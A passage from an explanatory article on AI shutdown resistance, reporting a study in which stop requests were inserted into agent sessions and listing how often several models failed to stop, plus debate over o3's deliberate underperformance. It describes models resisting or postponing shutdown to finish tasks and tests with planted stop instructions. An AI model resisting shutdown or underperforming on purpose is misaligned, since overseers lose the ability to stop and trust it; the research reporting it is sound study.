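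When rewording lowers the rate, it can also be unclear why. Adding that shutdown takes priority may remove a doubt or simply make the order stronger, and either could explain the drop. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), a later post on diagnosing misbehaviour, calls prompt changes its most effective way to check an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to know what a change alters. It argues that o3's deliberate underperformance in one test was almost entirely due to confusion about what the user wanted. A commenter strongly disagreed, citing more thorough experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3's behaviour depended on the consequences it faced.

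### When the request is clear and verified

An instruction to stop can also be unclear about who is giving it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions, taken from two sets of benchmark tasks and from real developers' conversations, and measured how seven current models responded in 63,000 tests. The models had a tool for checking whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. In one variation, the request was plain text that the models could not verify. In another, it was planted in the data the model was reading, where a careful agent should ignore it.

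The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The first two columns show how often a model failed to stop.

| Model | Request it could verify | Plain-text request | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
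| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the plain-text requests, but it always stopped for a request it could verify and rarely obeyed a planted one, so most of its apparent resistance was probably caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the second column partly because it stops for nearly anyone. As in DeepMind's test, the comparison is imperfect because the version with signatures also gave the models a defined way to stop.

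Based on the published percentages, the models failed to stop in roughly 300 of the 63,000 responses (0.5%) even after they had checked the signature and found it genuine, which removed the doubt about authority. Some of these were mistakes, such as agreeing to stop but choosing the action for postponing. In others the model put its work first. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and still asked for a delay because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Across the three sets of sessions, the models gave the priority of the task as their reason in 12% to 26% of all noncompliant responses. Another model assigned those labels after reading the responses, and Biyani and colleagues don't claim that the labels reveal the real motive.

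Some models also treated the request to stop as a reason to hurry. When told that its token budget was nearly exhausted and that it must stop immediately, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The order to stop was explicit, so ambiguity is a weak explanation. The model seems to have interpreted the whole message by what it meant for the task.

Unclear instructions therefore account for much of the shutdown resistance rate in Palisade's test. They account for nearly all of it in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, which stopped resisting once the prompt gave shutdown priority and told them how to comply. But they don't explain why models given the same prompt behaved differently. Even when the prompt was least clear, with no instruction about shutdown, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never interfered, while o3 usually did. Grok 4 kept resisting under an instruction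 that GPT-5 always followed. In the formula, $q$ depends on how ambiguous the instructions are, and $t$ depends on something about each model.

Training can change $t$, since o3's late checkpoint followed the stray hint about reward more often than its early checkpoint did when given the same wording.
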